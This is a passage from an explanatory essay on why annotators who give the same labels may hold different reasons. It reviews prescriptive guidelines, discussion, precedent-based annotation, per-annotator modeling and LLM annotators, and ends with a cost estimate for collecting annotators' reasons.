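3. The participant marks the examples that match what they meant.
4. Researchers look for cases that people decided the same way even though they chose different principles.

Developers could then train a model on these shared decisions. The advantage is that they would learn what people mean by a principle before building it into a model, but Caputo hadn't tested the proposal.

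The paper also acknowledges the serious weakness that language models may mostly write typical examples. Ruth and Ivan would agree on every typical lie, so the process would record agreement and miss the difference between them. It would be safer to write some examples specifically to divide people who chose different principles, and to keep the results even when they show no agreement.

### Narrower guidelines

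The most common remedy is to give annotators more exact instructions. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish *descriptive* annotation, in which annotators give their own views, from *prescriptive* annotation, in which they apply one view set out in the guidelines.

To compare the approaches, the researchers randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

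| What annotators received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally found the post hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition worked no better than asking for personal opinions, so the improvement came from the detail in the guidelines. This is strong evidence that guidelines can make labels match. The experiment didn't measure annotators' reasons, though people who follow the same detailed rules probably have more similar reasons.

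Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement in prescriptive annotation as a sign that annotators misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need work. This check is sensible, but it misses annotators who choose the same label for different reasons. The researchers also accept that guidelines always have gaps, where annotators fall back on personal judgment. Ruth and Ivan are most likely to differ in those gaps.

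An easy improvement is to have annotators record which guideline they applied. According to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), most projects don't do this, so they lose the link between guidelines and items. The paper found only one earlier project, on antisemitism, that required it. If separate guidelines covered false statements and misleading ones, Ruth and Ivan would tick different boxes on the first lie. But annotators can't use the boxes to record a reason that the project's designers never thought of.

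### Discussion

Talking can clear up simple misunderstandings, as it did for the annotators who sorted tweets into moral categories for Trager and colleagues.

Differences in criteria are harder to resolve. If Ruth thinks only false statements are deceptive, a conversation with Ivan may show them exactly where they differ, but one of them still has to give way or somebody else has to decide. Even if their criteria become more alike, the two may apply them too inconsistently to agree more often, as participants did in Brehmer's experiments.

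Discussion can be useful without producing complete agreement. If any one of Ana, Ben and Cara changed their mind about either condition, the vote on the conditions and the vote on the label would give the same result. Of the six possible changes, two lead to "harmful" and four to "not harmful," so the result depends on who changes their mind, which may have more to do with confidence than with accuracy. List and Pettit also cite Sunstein's work on group polarization as a reason to doubt that deliberation brings people closer to agreement.

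Annotators usually discuss only items with conflicting labels, so Ruth and Ivan would have nothing to discuss after ten matching labels. Project leads would need to pick items where the reasons conflict, or ask annotators to discuss an invented edge case, such as a true statement that hides a crash.

### Precedent

Instead of writing more rules, a project can ask annotators to follow earlier decisions. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested this in three steps:

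1. A program finds the 15 past cases whose text is most similar to the new one.
2. The annotator marks each case as a precedent or as one that doesn't apply.
3. The decisions in the chosen precedents determine the new decision.

In the version published in 2025, 95 people either rated how toxic posts were or decided whether to remove Reddit comments. Some worked with precedents and others with written rules. A language model did the same tasks. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate judgments were with precedents than with rules. Accuracy here means matching the real decisions of the relevant group.

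| Group whose decisions counted as correct | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| People who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| People who had seen toxic posts and been targets | +19.1 | +20.8 |
| Reddit's Coronavirus community | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| Reddit's Games community | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| Reddit's AmItheAsshole community | +3.3 (not significant) | +10.6 (not significant) |

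These are large gains, although the results for people are statistically less secure than those for the language model. (The four significant p-values for people range from 0.010 to 0.045.)

After reviewing the past cases, the participants also gave their own verdicts, which didn't have to follow those cases. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these verdicts were not significantly better than verdicts based on rules. In AmItheAsshole, they were 20 points better. So in most groups, reading similar cases didn't teach people the group's standard well enough to improve their own judgment. Precedents helped by replacing that judgment with the group's earlier decisions. Following precedents is a good way to get consistent labels, but it doesn't show that annotators share the group's reasons.

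The test also provides little evidence about edge cases. Chen and Zhang drew the past and new cases at random from the same datasets, so most new cases probably had close matches. Suppose the only precedents were the ten lies, and the new statement was the dealer's true but misleading claim about driving for two years without a scratch. Ivan would mark the lies as precedents, and Ruth would say they don't apply. Chen and Zhang's method would at least reveal this difference, since it records which precedents each person relied on.

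### Modeling each annotator's reasons

Perspectivists would rather keep annotators' different reasons than reconcile them. A project can store every annotator's explanations and train a program to predict what each person would say about a new item. Three papers from 2026 test parts of this idea.

Chen and colleagues first checked whether the four VariErr annotators have recognizable habits. A program given one label and explanation identified the annotator 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Averaging 50 responses from the same person raised this to 96%. The habits remained recognizable after the researchers removed features such as length and the use of words like "might," but the researchers still regard these habits as a mixture of reasoning and writing style.

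They then trained two small language models to imitate each annotator. The better one predicted the person's label 64% of the time, while always guessing "neutral" would have been right about half the time. Extra training on pairs of explanations for the same label left this accuracy almost unchanged but made the imitations slightly easier to recognize. Another language model, choosing among the four annotators' real responses to the item, matched an imitation to the right person 33% of the time, up from 30%.

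The extra training improved the model's reason on one item, where the premise is "He's a bad lot" and the hypothesis is that he is dishonest. The annotator chose neutral because bad people can be honest or dishonest. Before the extra training, the model wrote that he could also be a good person, which misses the annotator's point. Afterward, it gave the same reason as the annotator.

Sarumi and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 93.9 for predicting the same annotators' labels, compared with 70.5 for an earlier program that didn't use explanations. They credit the explanations, but the improvement must have another source. In one of their two designs, the part that generates explanations can't influence the part that predicts labels, and in the other, the label predictor is frozen while the explanation generator is trained.

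The program's predicted explanations had an average similarity of about 0.53 to the real ones. Explanations from different VariErr annotators are roughly as similar to each other when everyone chose the same label. The measurements may not be exactly comparable, but a similarity of 0.53 is not good evidence that the program captured each person's own reasons.

Replacing annotators with language models could save more money, but Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation* that models are not "drop-in replacements" for people. The researchers gave models the same NLI instructions as people and treated each response as a participant. They varied the responses by changing the models' settings, using several sizes of one model, or combining different models. Groups of models could produce a spread of labels similar to people's,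 but they had their own peculiar judgments and patterns of disagreement. Their explanations were also longer than people's and much less varied in style.

A compromise is to collect labels from people and explanations from a model. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) tests this for NLI because human explanations take so much work to collect. The model receives the two sentences and a label, then writes an explanation. These explanations can help estimate how people's labels are distributed, but like the e-SNLI explanations, they don't show why anyone chose the label. A model could write a good explanation of why the ten lies are deceptive without revealing whether Ruth cares about falsehood or intent.

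Storing people's reasons costs money and may also compromise their privacy. Chen and colleagues warn that repeated explanations may reveal an annotator's politics or culture, and that modeling individuals requires consent.

### When are reasons worth the cost?

The value of knowing annotators' reasons depends mostly on how much future items will differ from the ones they have already labeled. Caputo, in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, makes a similar point about judges, who rely more on values when a new case differs in important ways from precedent. A rough calculation is:

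errors prevented = N × s × d × f

- N is the number of future items.
- s is the share of them on which features that used to occur together come apart.
- d is the chance that the label on such an item will be wrong by the project's standard.
- f is the share of those errors that knowing the reasons would prevent.

Suppose a developer expects 100,000 car listings, and 2% of them contain either a falsehood or misleading wording but not both. If 40% of the labels on those listings would be wrong, and knowing the raters' reasons would prevent half of these errors, the developer would avoid 400 errors. If five raters each explained 200 labels at three minutes per explanation, the work would take 50 hours, or 7.5 minutes per error prevented. This is probably worthwhile, especially since a reward model can apply what it learns from one wrong label to many answers.

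If the features diverged on only 0.01% of listings, the same 50 hours would prevent two errors. Most developers would be better off spending the time on something else, unless those errors were very serious.

The developer should estimate s first. It can take a sample of the listings it expects and check whether each is false and whether it is misleading. If every listing in a random sample of 300 is either both false and misleading or neither, s is probably below 1%. But a sample of used-car listings is weak evidence of what will happen when the chatbot starts giving medical advice, so a planned change of users or subject is a reason to collect new evidence.

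If s is large enough to matter, the project team can start with the evidence that is easiest to collect. If the team already knows which conditions might matter, annotators can tick the ones that apply and label a few items altered so that some of the conditions hold and others don't. Free-text explanations are most useful when nobody knows what the conditions are, and a few hundred may be enough to identify which ones to list as checkboxes.
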